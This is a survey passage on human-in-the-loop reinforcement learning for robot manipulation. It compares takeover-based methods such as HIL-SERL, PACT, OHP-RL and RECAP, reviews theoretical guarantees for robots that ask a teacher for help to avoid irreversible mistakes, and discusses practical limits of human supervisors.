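HIL-SERL starts each task with an untrained policy. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that already works fairly well, such as a vision-language-action model, and leave it unchanged. A small second network learns to adjust its movements:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{adjust}}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the adjustment, which keeps exploration close to the original policy's actions. When the teacher steps in, their input replaces the network's adjustment in the same formula, so the teacher adjusts the robot's action instead of taking full control. If that isn't enough, the teacher can end the attempt and reset the robot.

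On three tasks with industrial plugs, the original policies succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. With the adjustments, their success rate rose to over 90% after 40 to 90 minutes of practice. With the same practice time, HIL-SERL did worse when a task required precise control of both position and angle.

Liu and colleagues also measured safety, which is rare in this literature. They counted the robot's automatic emergency stops, which happen when it reaches a joint limit or meets too much force. During an hour of learning to push a plug into its socket, the robot made 15 stops without a teacher and 2 with one. Both versions had the same starting policy and demonstrations, so this is good evidence that the teacher prevented dangerous contact.

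This comparison covers only one hour of training per method on one task. The count of 15 to 2 also leaves out any dangerous situation that the teacher ended by hand before the automatic stop, so the true difference in danger may be smaller. A force sensor can also help with rough contact. Adding one raised success on the plug task from 50% to 93%, because the arm hid the socket from the cameras and the robot could otherwise press too hard without detecting it.

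### When a rescue looks like success

Takeovers can also lead the robot to overvalue its own mistakes. Suppose it pushes a peg towards the edge of the bench, and the teacher takes over, brings the peg back and puts it in the hole. The attempt ends with a reward of 1, which the algorithm passes back through the whole recording, including the bad push. With a discount factor of 0.98, a push 20 steps before the end can receive a value of 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

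The better the teacher is at catching pegs, the less the robot learns about what happens when nobody catches them, which is a concern for anyone who relies on takeovers for safety. HIL-SERL's reward makes this worse because a lost peg and a harmless timeout both earn 0.

Another group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), address the problem in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Their method, PACT, first trains a network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. If the estimate falls by more than 4.5 percentage points within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as suspect. It then compares the robot's action with the teacher's at the moment of the takeover:

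$$A = \max\bigl(Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{teacher}}),\ 0\bigr)$$

If the robot's action has a value of 0.6 and the teacher's has 0.5, A is 0.1. PACT subtracts the full 0.1 from the learning target at the end of the suspect stretch, but only about 5% of it at the beginning, where the actions may have been harmless. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the teacher's action and away from the one that led to the takeover.

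These are the averages over five tasks on a real arm:

| Measure | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of training steps under the teacher's control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

Multiplying the last two rows for each task suggests that the teacher steered for roughly 24 minutes per task with PACT, compared with 40 with HIL-SERL. This is a useful reduction, but the teacher still had to watch for the full hour.

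PACT may correct too much. On the suspect stretches, HIL-SERL's values were 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the returns that followed, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 lower. For a robot that can break things, undervaluing a bad push is better than overvaluing it. But the formula can miss an overvalued push, because A is 0 whenever the network already gives the teacher's action the higher value, even if the bad push's value is still far too high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the progress estimate may fail on tasks that involve repetition or going backwards. They didn't measure whether PACT reduces collisions or damage.

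### What a takeover says about the robot's action

A teacher who grabs the controller in a hurry may not choose a particularly good action. The takeover shows only that the teacher's action seemed better than the robot's. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) build on this in *OHP-RL*, which stores both actions and adds a term to the training objective:

$$\beta(s)\,\bigl(\lVert a - a_{\text{teacher}}\rVert - \lVert a - a_{\text{robot}}\rVert\bigr)$$

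Here a is the action that the current policy would take. Reducing this term moves the policy towards the teacher's action and away from the rejected one. The weight β(s) is large in situations where the teacher's action still has a higher estimated value than the policy's own, and training pushes the weight towards zero in situations where nobody took over.

Mo and colleagues compared several methods on a real arm. The table shows success without a teacher after training.

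| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SIL-RI (also imitates the takeovers) | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO (no task reward) | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

HACO did very well in the driving simulator but collapsed on manipulation. Mo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing task reward, so a takeover method that works for driving may not suit manipulation.

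With the sandbag, OHP-RL's success rate was 68%, barely better than SIL-RI's 66%. When the researchers had the teacher only move the arm away from danger, without bringing it closer to the goal, OHP-RL's rate fell to 52% and SIL-RI's to 30%. This is the paper's most useful result for safety, because in an emergency a teacher may only have time to pull the arm clear.

The direct evidence about safety is weaker. The robot has to press the bell from above, because a sideways approach could tip it over. Mo and colleagues show that a policy trained without preferences often moved sideways near the button, while OHP-RL's came down from above. They also show that β was largest in this risky area. But they didn't count the sideways approaches, and the success rates are little help in detecting them, because four of the six methods tested succeeded at least 98% of the time.

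HIL-SERL had a 100% success rate in its original paper, but averaged 50% in Mo and colleagues' tests and 58% in the comparison with PACT. The tasks, robots and training times were different, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Still, a group that installs HIL-SERL on a new robot shouldn't expect it to succeed every time.

### Corrections for a large model

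The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes its method RECAP as training with demonstrations, coaching with corrections, and practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *π∗0.6* to improve a vision-language-action model that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

RECAP trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for failure. It uses these predictions to score each stretch of behaviour. Suppose the network predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The prediction has fallen by 80 in 50 steps, so this stretch has an *advantage* of 30. If the advantage is above a threshold, RECAP labels the recorded actions "Advantage: positive", and otherwise it gives them a negative label. The model that controls the robot trains on all the recorded actions, with these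 labels as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the model always receives the positive label, which makes it produce the better kind of behaviour.

The teacher's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the network predicts. Amin and colleagues admit that this has limits, because the teacher may not act well and taking over disrupts the robot's work. The prediction network may also share HIL-SERL's difficulty with rescued attempts. It learns from how attempts ended, so it may predict only a small delay from a dangerous position if a teacher always saves the robot from it.

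On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. For assembling boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers.

How much the takeovers contributed is unclear. In one test, the robot learned to fold T-shirts over two rounds without corrections, and its successes per hour rose by 50%. In another, RECAP removed a specific folding mistake without corrections and reached 97% success. Leaving out the robot's own practice made the results worse, but Amin and colleagues give no matching result for leaving out only the takeovers. They say that the relative value of practice and takeovers depends on the task and that using both generally works best.

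### Where the damage goes in the results

All five systems treat some kinds of harm as failed attempts, but only HiL-ResRL's results include a separate count of dangerous events during training.

| System | An example of harm that makes an attempt fail | Dangerous events during training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Toppling the Jenga tower | No count |
| HiL-ResRL | A dangerous state that forces a reset | 2 emergency stops in an hour, compared with 15 without a teacher |
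| OHP-RL | Tipping over the bell | No count |
| PACT | Dropping a block | No count |
| RECAP | Spilling coffee or damaging a box | No count |

RECAP halved the failures in making espresso, but this may mean either that the robot spilled less coffee or just that it finished within the time limit more often. Amin and colleagues say that most failures with the boxes were timeouts.

HACO's training in the driving simulator showed that takeovers can prevent a lot of harm, but there is little evidence from physical arms. More figures like HiL-ResRL's should be easy to collect, since an arm that stops automatically can record each stop.

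### A teacher and a model together

None of these experiments shows whether a model-free robot watched by a person is safer than an autonomous model-based one. A fair test would need to compare four robots: one with a model, one with a teacher, one with both and one with neither. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) ran a small version of this test in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*.

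The learners moved around two simulated grids, one with fire and one with water. The model-based learner explored at random for 50 episodes to learn what its actions did, then planned with its model for another 150. A model-free policy started from its successful attempts and practised for a further 1,000 episodes. The baseline was a policy that used model-free learning throughout.

In the versions with a teacher, a person watched the first 1,000 steps and blocked dangerous actions, which forced the learner to choose again. A network trained on the person's decisions then blocked actions in the person's place. The table shows how many times each learner entered the fire or water during training.

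| Learner | Fire grid, no blocking | Fire grid, with blocking | Water grid, no blocking | Water grid, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 54 | 188 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 7 | 100 | 22 |

The model-based learner without a teacher had fewer accidents than the model-free learner with one, slightly fewer in the fire grid and far fewer in the water grid. This suggests that a robot watched by a teacher is not always safer than one that learns alone.

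But the combination was by far the safest. With blocking, the model-based learner had only 7 accidents in the fire grid and 22 in the water grid. It would have had about 16 and 84 if blocking had reduced accidents by the same proportion for both learners. One reason is that the blocking network learned more from the model-based learner's data. In the water grid, after 1,000 steps of human decisions, the network caught all the dangerous actions in a test set and was right 89% of the time overall, compared with 96% and 78% when it was trained on the model-free learner's data. Prakash and colleagues think that the model-based learner explored more randomly and so gave the network more varied examples.

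These results may not carry over to a robot arm. A learner that steps into the fire on a grid can start again, and the model-free algorithm was old and inefficient. HIL-SERL's algorithm learns much more from each trial, so it would probably have fewer accidents, and the advantage of a model might shrink. On real arms, MoDem-V2, which plans with a learned model, took about as long to train without takeovers as HIL-SERL did for most of its tasks, but the tasks were different, so the training times don't show whether the results carry over.

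## Can asking for help guarantee safety?

Experiments like these can show that a teacher reduced accidents on a particular grid or workbench, but a guarantee has to cover situations that nobody has tested. Since 2019, a few theorists have proved such guarantees, showing that under certain assumptions a robot that asks for help can avoid irreversible mistakes nearly as well as its teacher while asking less and less often. No physical robot fully meets those assumptions, and outside toy problems the theorems allow so many requests that the robot might save its teacher little or no work.

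### Regret, and how one mistake ruins it

Theorists measure the cost of learning by *regret*, which is the reward that some reference policy would have collected minus the reward that the robot did collect, including everything it lost while learning:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{reference}}\right] - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{robot}}\right]$$

Regret is the total reward a robot loses compared with a reference policy, which may be the best possible policy or the teacher's own. An algorithm succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. If regret is √T, for example, the robot loses 10 points in 100 steps (0.1 per step) and 1,000 points in a million steps (0.001 per step).

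A single irreversible mistake can leave the robot far behind the reference. If the reference earns 1 point per step and the robot, after ten steps, enters a dead end where it earns nothing, it will be nearly a million points behind after a million steps. The Heaven or Hell problem shows that no algorithm can rule out such a mistake without an extra assumption.

Most guarantees therefore assume that errors are recoverable or that the robot can be reset, as Abbeel and Ng's does, or they judge the robot only by how well it acts from its current state. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to meet this last standard explore at random, so they eventually enter every dead end they encounter.

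### Handing over actions that might be traps

Kosoy drops these assumptions and adds a teacher. The robot starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each one describes what every action does and how the teacher behaves. The robot then works like this:

1. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the likelier ones, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
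2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it still considers possible. If any of them implies that the teacher would never take this action here, the robot lets the teacher act instead.
3. It observes the result, and the teacher's action if there was one, and updates the probability of each hypothesis.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In every state, the teacher must never take an action that reduces the reward obtainable in the long run, such as entering a dead end, and must take an optimal action with a probability greater than some number ε.

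The robot can therefore treat anything the teacher might do as safe, which allows it to do better than the teacher. Suppose a teacher knows two safe ways to fit a peg but uses the quicker one only 10% of the time. Once the robot learns that the quicker way is safe, it can fit the peg that way every time. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so a robot that always handed over control would not do well enough. For example, if every action is safe, even a teacher who acts at random can meet both conditions, and a robot that always deferred to that teacher would perform just as badly.

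Requests become rare because each one is informative. The robot hands over control only when its hypotheses disagree about what the teacher might do, so the teacher's action helps to separate them. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so it eventually runs out of such questions. As long as it doesn't discard the true hypothesis, the proof limits the expected number of requests to

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\ln\left(1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon-1}\right)}$$

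With 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the limit is about 121,000 requests. The chance of discarding the true hypothesis can be as high as η(N − 1), or about 10%, and after that the robot has no protection. Lowering η to 0.0001 reduces this risk to about 1% but raises the limit to 1.2 million requests. A real robot might need far fewer, but it would face the same trade-off, because it has to accept some risk to stop asking.

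The finite list of hypotheses is probably the most serious restriction, because a hundred complete descriptions of a workbench and its teacher are unlikely to include the true one. Kosoy also requires a finite number of states, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models, including models in which the effect of an action depends on everything that has happened so far. Their robot takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models.

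Suppose (with invented numbers) that the robot has three models of what happens when it squeezes a peg harder: the peg goes in (70%), slips harmlessly (27%) or snaps (3%). With β = 0.95, the first two models are enough because they total 97%, so the robot ignores the possibility of snapping. With β = 0.98, it has to include all three, and the worst-case value of squeezing drops to zero.

A robot this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it also has a teacher. Before acting, it draws one world model and one model of the teacher at random from its beliefs. It asks for help if the teacher's value in that world model exceeds the robot's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking tends to zero and that the robot eventually does at least as well as the teacher. It can also do better.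 For example, if the teacher tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the robot learns to take the better action more than half the time.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For any event E that the robot's models are rich enough to detect, the probability that the robot is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

Here w is the probability the robot initially gave the true model. The number c_E compares this with the probability of a rival model, which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can distinguish the two before E happens, so the rival does not become less plausible relative to the true model. If β is high enough to keep the rival in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot chooses something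 else or asks.

This result is remarkable because nobody has to describe E in advance. The danger check that Martínez and colleagues added to REX-D can usually protect pegs only after the robot has lost one, while Cohen and Hutter's robot could avoid losing the first.

The guarantee requires extreme caution. If c_E × w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher control the robot for a long time at the start, which would in effect raise w. The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened before, so if the teacher snaps a peg, the guarantee no longer covers snapping pegs. The method can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of models, and the theorems don't establish how many steps it takes for requests to become rare.

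A related agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a teacher, has some experimental support. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reports 20 runs on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with traps. The teacher avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked the teacher for help on about 6.7% of steps and outperformed both the teacher and three agents without a teacher, which explored until they fell into the traps.

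### Why a perfect teacher may not be enough

A robot that can't visit every state has to apply what the teacher said in one situation to similar ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when a robot can do this without a list of world models.

In this setting, μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the robot takes action y in situation x. The chance of finishing a job without catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. If every step is 99.9% safe, the robot gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Regret is the teacher's chance of finishing the job without catastrophe minus the robot's. The robot never observes μ and learns only from the teacher's answers.

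The central assumption is *local generalisation*. If π(x) is the teacher's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Using the teacher's answer from a similar situation is almost as safe as using the right answer, but the possible added risk grows as the situations become less similar. If L is 0.01 per degree of tilt, using an answer given for a peg that leans two degrees more or less adds at most two percentage points of risk.

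Local generalisation alone doesn't guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps, worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that in some problems the teacher is perfectly safe but the robot is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

To see why, imagine that situations lie on a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe follows no pattern, so the teacher's answer in one section doesn't help the robot in any other. If there are many more sections than requests for help, the robot has to guess in most sections.

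Suppose a job has a million steps, the robot makes 1,000 requests, and a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections. The robot never gets an answer for at least 90% of the sections, so it guesses about 900,000 times and is wrong about 450,000 times. With L = 1, local generalisation allows an average danger of 1 in 40,000 per mistake. The robot's chance of finishing the job is then about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the teacher would always succeed.

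With one section per step, each mistake would be so mild that the robot would have a fair chance of surviving even if it were always wrong. The proof therefore uses fewer sections than steps, but more sections than requests.

### Act if the situation is familiar, otherwise ask

The counterexample works because the teacher's answers follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that a robot could learn if mistakes were harmless. One such class is the set of rules "stand the peg up if it leans more than z degrees, otherwise place it", where the robot doesn't know z. The usual test of whether a class is learnable is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of z would make the robot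 stand up the straighter of two pegs and place the other directly. In the counterexample, the dimension grows with the number of sections.

For a class like this, the theorem also requires that situations don't cluster too tightly. Otherwise, an opponent could keep the robot uncertain by repeatedly presenting pegs right at the boundary of what it knows.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a check on distance:

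1. The learner proposes an action, based on a weighted vote among candidate policies.
2. The robot looks through its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the teacher chose *that same action*.
3. If the distance is at most a threshold, the robot takes the proposed action.
4. If it is greater, the robot asks, does what the teacher says, and stores the answer.
5. Now and then, at random, the robot asks anyway. Candidate policies that disagree with the teacher lose weight.

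Suppose the threshold is 3°, and the teacher has said "place" for a peg leaning 2° and "stand it up" for one leaning 20°. If the learner proposes placing a new peg leaning 4°, the robot goes ahead, because the nearest "place" answer is 2° away. If the learner proposes placing a peg leaning 19°, the robot asks the teacher, because the only stored answer within 3° is "stand it up".

The learner limits how many mistakes the robot makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The total added risk is therefore at most L × (threshold) × (expected number of mistakes). The robot uses a smaller threshold for longer jobs, so the total added risk tends to zero as jobs get longer. The share of steps on which the robot asks for help also tends to zero.

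In several of the neural-network methods, a robot that is confident but wrong never asks for help, so it never discovers its mistake. Random requests address this problem, but they also burden the teacher, who has to answer questions about situations the robot already classifies as familiar.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot can avoid catastrophe and still get nothing done. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a robot could also earn a high reward in an environment without resets, while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, even with infinitely many states. They do so through three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

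- **From constant feedback to occasional requests.** Standard learners see the correct action after every step. The robot instead asks on a random k of the T steps, on average, and learns only from those. If the standard learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the robot makes at most (T/k) × R(k) in T steps.
- **From few mistakes to little danger.** The distance check makes each remaining mistake nearly harmless.
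- **From little danger to high reward.** This step doesn't change the algorithm at all.

The last reduction works because the robot never observes how dangerous its actions are, so its behaviour can't depend on the danger. The safety guarantee therefore holds at once for every definition of danger that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can choose definitions based on which states the robot reaches next. Since the robot does nearly as well as the teacher under all of them, it must end up in nearly the same range of states as the teacher would.

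The proof then splits regret into two parts. Let s be the robot's states, a its actions, and s* the states that the teacher would have reached from the same start:

$$\underbrace{E\sum_t \left[r(s^*_t,\pi(s^*_t)) - r(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]}_{\text{loss from worse states}} + \underbrace{E\sum_t \left[r(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\right]}_{\text{loss from worse actions}}$$

Once a peg has rolled out of reach, the teacher could do no better than the robot, so the loss from worse actions is zero. The loss from worse states keeps growing, because the teacher would not have lost the peg. A standard based only on the robot's current state leaves out this second loss. Plaut and colleagues show that the two losses add up to at most T + 1 times the total added danger from the previous reduction.

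These guarantees measure regret against the teacher rather than the best possible policy, so a robot that only matches a mediocre teacher has zero regret. Kosoy's theorem gives a stronger guarantee in this respect, but only for a finite world.

### What each dimension costs

If it takes n numbers to describe a state, the limits on both regret and requests grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The next table shows what this means for a job of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

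| Numbers per state | Example | Regret, and also requests | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tilt of a peg | 32,000 | 3% |
| 6 | The position and orientation of a peg | 373,000 | 37% |
| 32 | A camera image as compressed by LS3 | 811,000 | 81% |

The robot needs stored answers close to every situation it may meet. If each answer covers a tenth of the range in each dimension, covering one dimension takes ten answers, and covering a six-dimensional space takes a million.

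The share of steps on which the robot asks for help falls very slowly. With six dimensions, it would fall to 3% only after 10²¹ steps, or about 160 trillion years at five seconds per action.

The omitted factors raise the regret limit further. One is a logarithm, which is about 14 for a million steps. With the logarithm included, six dimensions and the other constants set to 1, the limit is higher than the worst possible regret, so it guarantees nothing.

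These are upper limits, and a robot that mostly faces similar situations should need far fewer requests. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand would improve the limits considerably, because the teacher would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering requests. Demonstrations at the start could provide this data.

### The assumptions at a real workbench

The algorithm doesn't have to know L, but it needs a measure of distance under which nearby states are almost equally safe for the same action. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. For example, a hairline crack barely changes a camera image of a peg, but may determine whether the peg snaps. Contact is also difficult, because a gripper that is a millimetre out of place can knock over a peg it would otherwise have held. Local generalisation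 may still hold there, but with an L so large that the guarantee is worthless.

Existing detectors, including Diff-DAgger's, fall well short of this.

The teacher's answer also has to arrive before the action is due. In the theorems, the robot sees the state, asks, gets the answer and acts within one step, and nothing changes in the meantime. This assumption is reasonable for an arm that can stop above the bench, but not for a helicopter or a peg that has already started to roll.

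The most demanding assumption may be that the teacher is safe in every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell guarantee only that the robot will be nearly as safe as its teacher. They suggest that if no almost perfectly safe teacher exists for a high-stakes task, it may be better not to use the robot for it. The teacher must be safe in whatever states the *robot* gets into, such as an arm twisted against its joint limit with a peg half out of the gripper. In Kosoy's scheme, a single mistake by the teacher could cause harm, because the robot treats anything the teacher might do as safe.

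Takeovers don't avoid this difficulty. Cohen and Hutter point out that a teacher who would never cause a disaster themselves may still fail to recognise a sequence of robot actions that leads to one.

The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* is also computationally demanding, because it keeps a weight for each policy in a set that approximates the whole class. For a VC dimension of 3 and a million steps, the standard upper bound on the set's size is about 7 × 10²² policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

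### Has anyone tried this on a robot?

Asking for help apparently cannot guarantee safety. The papers by Kosoy, by Cohen and Hutter, and by Plaut and colleagues contain proofs but no robot trials, and Mentee's grid is very different from a real workbench. The closest experiment is probably by Xie and colleagues, whose simulated robots called for help when stuck but had no safety guarantee.

Roboticists have independently developed similar rules for practical systems, though. Chernova and Veloso's robot also checked its distance from the nearest demonstrated state, but it accepted any nearby demonstration, regardless of which action the teacher had taken there. Requiring the teacher's action to match the robot's proposed action would be an easy change, and roboticists could test it without accepting any of the theorem's assumptions.

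Some guarantees can also be proved without a teacher, if the robot can always safely do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a robot that chooses between doing nothing, which earns 0, and following an existing policy, which can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount. The robot follows the policy only in fairly familiar situations where past results haven't shown the policy to be harmful. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the robot's average regret tends to zero.

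However, a robot doesn't learn by doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will approach zero, and the robot's best course is never to act. A robot that has only seen upright pegs could safely leave one lying on its side alone indefinitely, but it would need a teacher to get the peg into the hole.

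## What happens when the teacher is absent, slow or wrong?

A robot that relies on a teacher to get a peg that is lying down into its hole needs someone who answers in time, understands the question, knows the best action, and can perform it on that robot. Many experiments on asking for help couldn't test these assumptions because the teacher was a computer program that answered immediately and followed a good plan or policy. Results from experiments with human teachers are less reassuring.

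### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

Jiang and colleagues had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's identifications of objects. In one session the robot sent no alerts, so the person had to notice any trouble. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a policy that had learned when help is useful decided when to send an alert.

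| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | none | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

This is good evidence that well-timed requests are better than constant watching when the teacher has other work to do. Multiplying the number of alerts by the recovery time suggests that the robot spent about four minutes of each session waiting and recovering with the fixed rule, and about two with learned alerts. (The difference in recovery time alone could be due to chance.)

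Even with learned alerts, 37% of calls led to no useful help. An exploring robot only loses time when this happens, but a robot holding a fragile part needs a plan for what to do if no help comes.

Ten-minute sessions also can't show how well a teacher's attention holds up over a working day. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fleet-DAgger* that people who watch robots for long periods get tired and can't concentrate on many robots at once. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* cites fatigue and inconsistent response times as reasons to replace the teacher who watches the robot. Neither paper measured fatigue, so we can't assume that a teacher who catches most mistakes in the first hour will still do so in the eighth.

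### How far a robot moves in two seconds

Suppose a teacher takes two seconds to answer. An arm that keeps moving at 25 cm per second covers 50 cm in that time, enough to cross much of a workbench. To be safe, it must send its request at least this far from the danger:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the delay, and a is how hard it can brake. If the arm brakes as soon as it sends the request, only the second term applies, and the arm stops in just over a centimetre with braking of 2.5 m/s². A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds, and needs about 12 more to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s².

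Two seconds is also optimistic. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to resume after an alert, although this includes the time it needed to follow the person's instructions.

Stopping the arm doesn't stop the peg once the robot has released it. A peg that rolls at 20 cm per second reaches an edge 30 cm away in 1.5 seconds, before the teacher answers, so the robot has to ask before it lets go.

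### What to do while waiting

The simplest option is for the robot to hold still. In *ROVE* (2026), a system for teaching humanoid robots, a supervisor pauses the robot's policy when it seems about to fail, and a second person then prepares to take control. The robot could also retreat to a known safe position, or work on a part of the task that doesn't depend on the teacher's answer, as REX-D does with its subgoals.

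Sometimes stopping is dangerous. A walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. These robots need a fallback that works without a teacher, such as finishing the step or pulling over. Engineers have to test the fallback beforehand, because the robot will use it when nobody is helping. If no fallback exists, the robot should ask at the last point where it can still wait safely.

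The system also needs a rule for what a robot does when its request goes unanswered. In Fleet-DAgger, the robot continues with its own policy unless it is already stuck. This keeps the fleet productive, but a robot that can break things should not continue without an answer.

### One person, many robots

Requests free the teacher to help other robots, which is one of their main advantages over takeovers. Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors, which were themselves trained programs. All the robots shared one policy, so a correction to one of them helped to train the whole fleet. The aim was to get the most out of the supervisors' time:

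$$\text{return on human effort} = \frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward of the fleet}}{1 + \text{total time spent helping}}$$

The best scheme for deciding which robot the supervisors should help first scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. For an initial period, it left stuck robots idle so that the supervisors could spend their time teaching. After that, it prioritized stuck robots, then robots that were uncertain what to do, and finally robots that were likely to get stuck or damaged.

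This order makes sense for productivity but is questionable for safety, because a robot that is about to fall usually needs help more urgently than one that has already fallen. On the hardest simulated task, turning a cube in a robot hand, the scheme led to more dropped cubes than the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suggest that this happened because prompt resets gave an incompetent policy more chances to fail.

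They also tested the scheme on four real robot arms with two people helping over the internet, where its advantage was small. One reason was that people often chose arbitrarily between equally good ways of pushing a block. The robots' networks learned this variation as uncertainty, so the robots asked for help even when any choice would have worked.

The model also assumes that supervisors always know what every robot is doing, can switch between robots instantly, and never face a network delay. The figures would probably be worse with a real supervisor, who has to work out what has gone wrong each time.

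*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of a single robot to estimate how busy one person would be helping ten. On the most demanding of its four tasks, which involves a test tube, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation. Ten such robots would keep the person busy 31% of the time. The other three tasks would take between 8.5% and 23.6% of the person's time.

Average load can hide long waits, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the calls in the test-tube task come at random and last 20 seconds on average. A standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 7 seconds with ten robots, and the person is already busy when about a quarter of calls come in. With thirty robots, the average wait is about a minute. That may be acceptable if each robot can pause safely, but not if it has to hold something hot.

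### Replacing the teacher with a program

Several systems from 2026 try to automate the corrections that people make during HIL-SERL training. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, began from the observation that most of a teacher's work goes into robots that are getting nowhere, not robots that are in danger. Their program predicts the result of the robot's current action and gives it a value V, from 0 for no progress to 1 for success. It then calculates

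$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i\,\bigl[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\bigr]$$

where ε is the progress that the robot should make at each step, K is the number of recent steps considered, and γ gives less weight to older ones. Suppose that ε is 0.02 and V has been stuck at 0.3 for five steps. Leaving out γ, the shortfall is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, and R is 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07. If V were stuck at 0.9 instead, R would be only 0.01, because the robot has nearly finished.

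When R is high enough, the program searches its memory for a similar situation from which a robot recovered, and steers the arm towards the state that robot reached. Across five tasks on a real arm, the average success rate rose from 81% with HIL-SERL to 88%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%.

The reduction in human control is more convincing than the difference in success rate. Each success rate comes from only 100 test runs, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. When the same research group later compared the two methods on a partly different set of tasks, the success rates were identical, but UniIntervene again needed much less human control.

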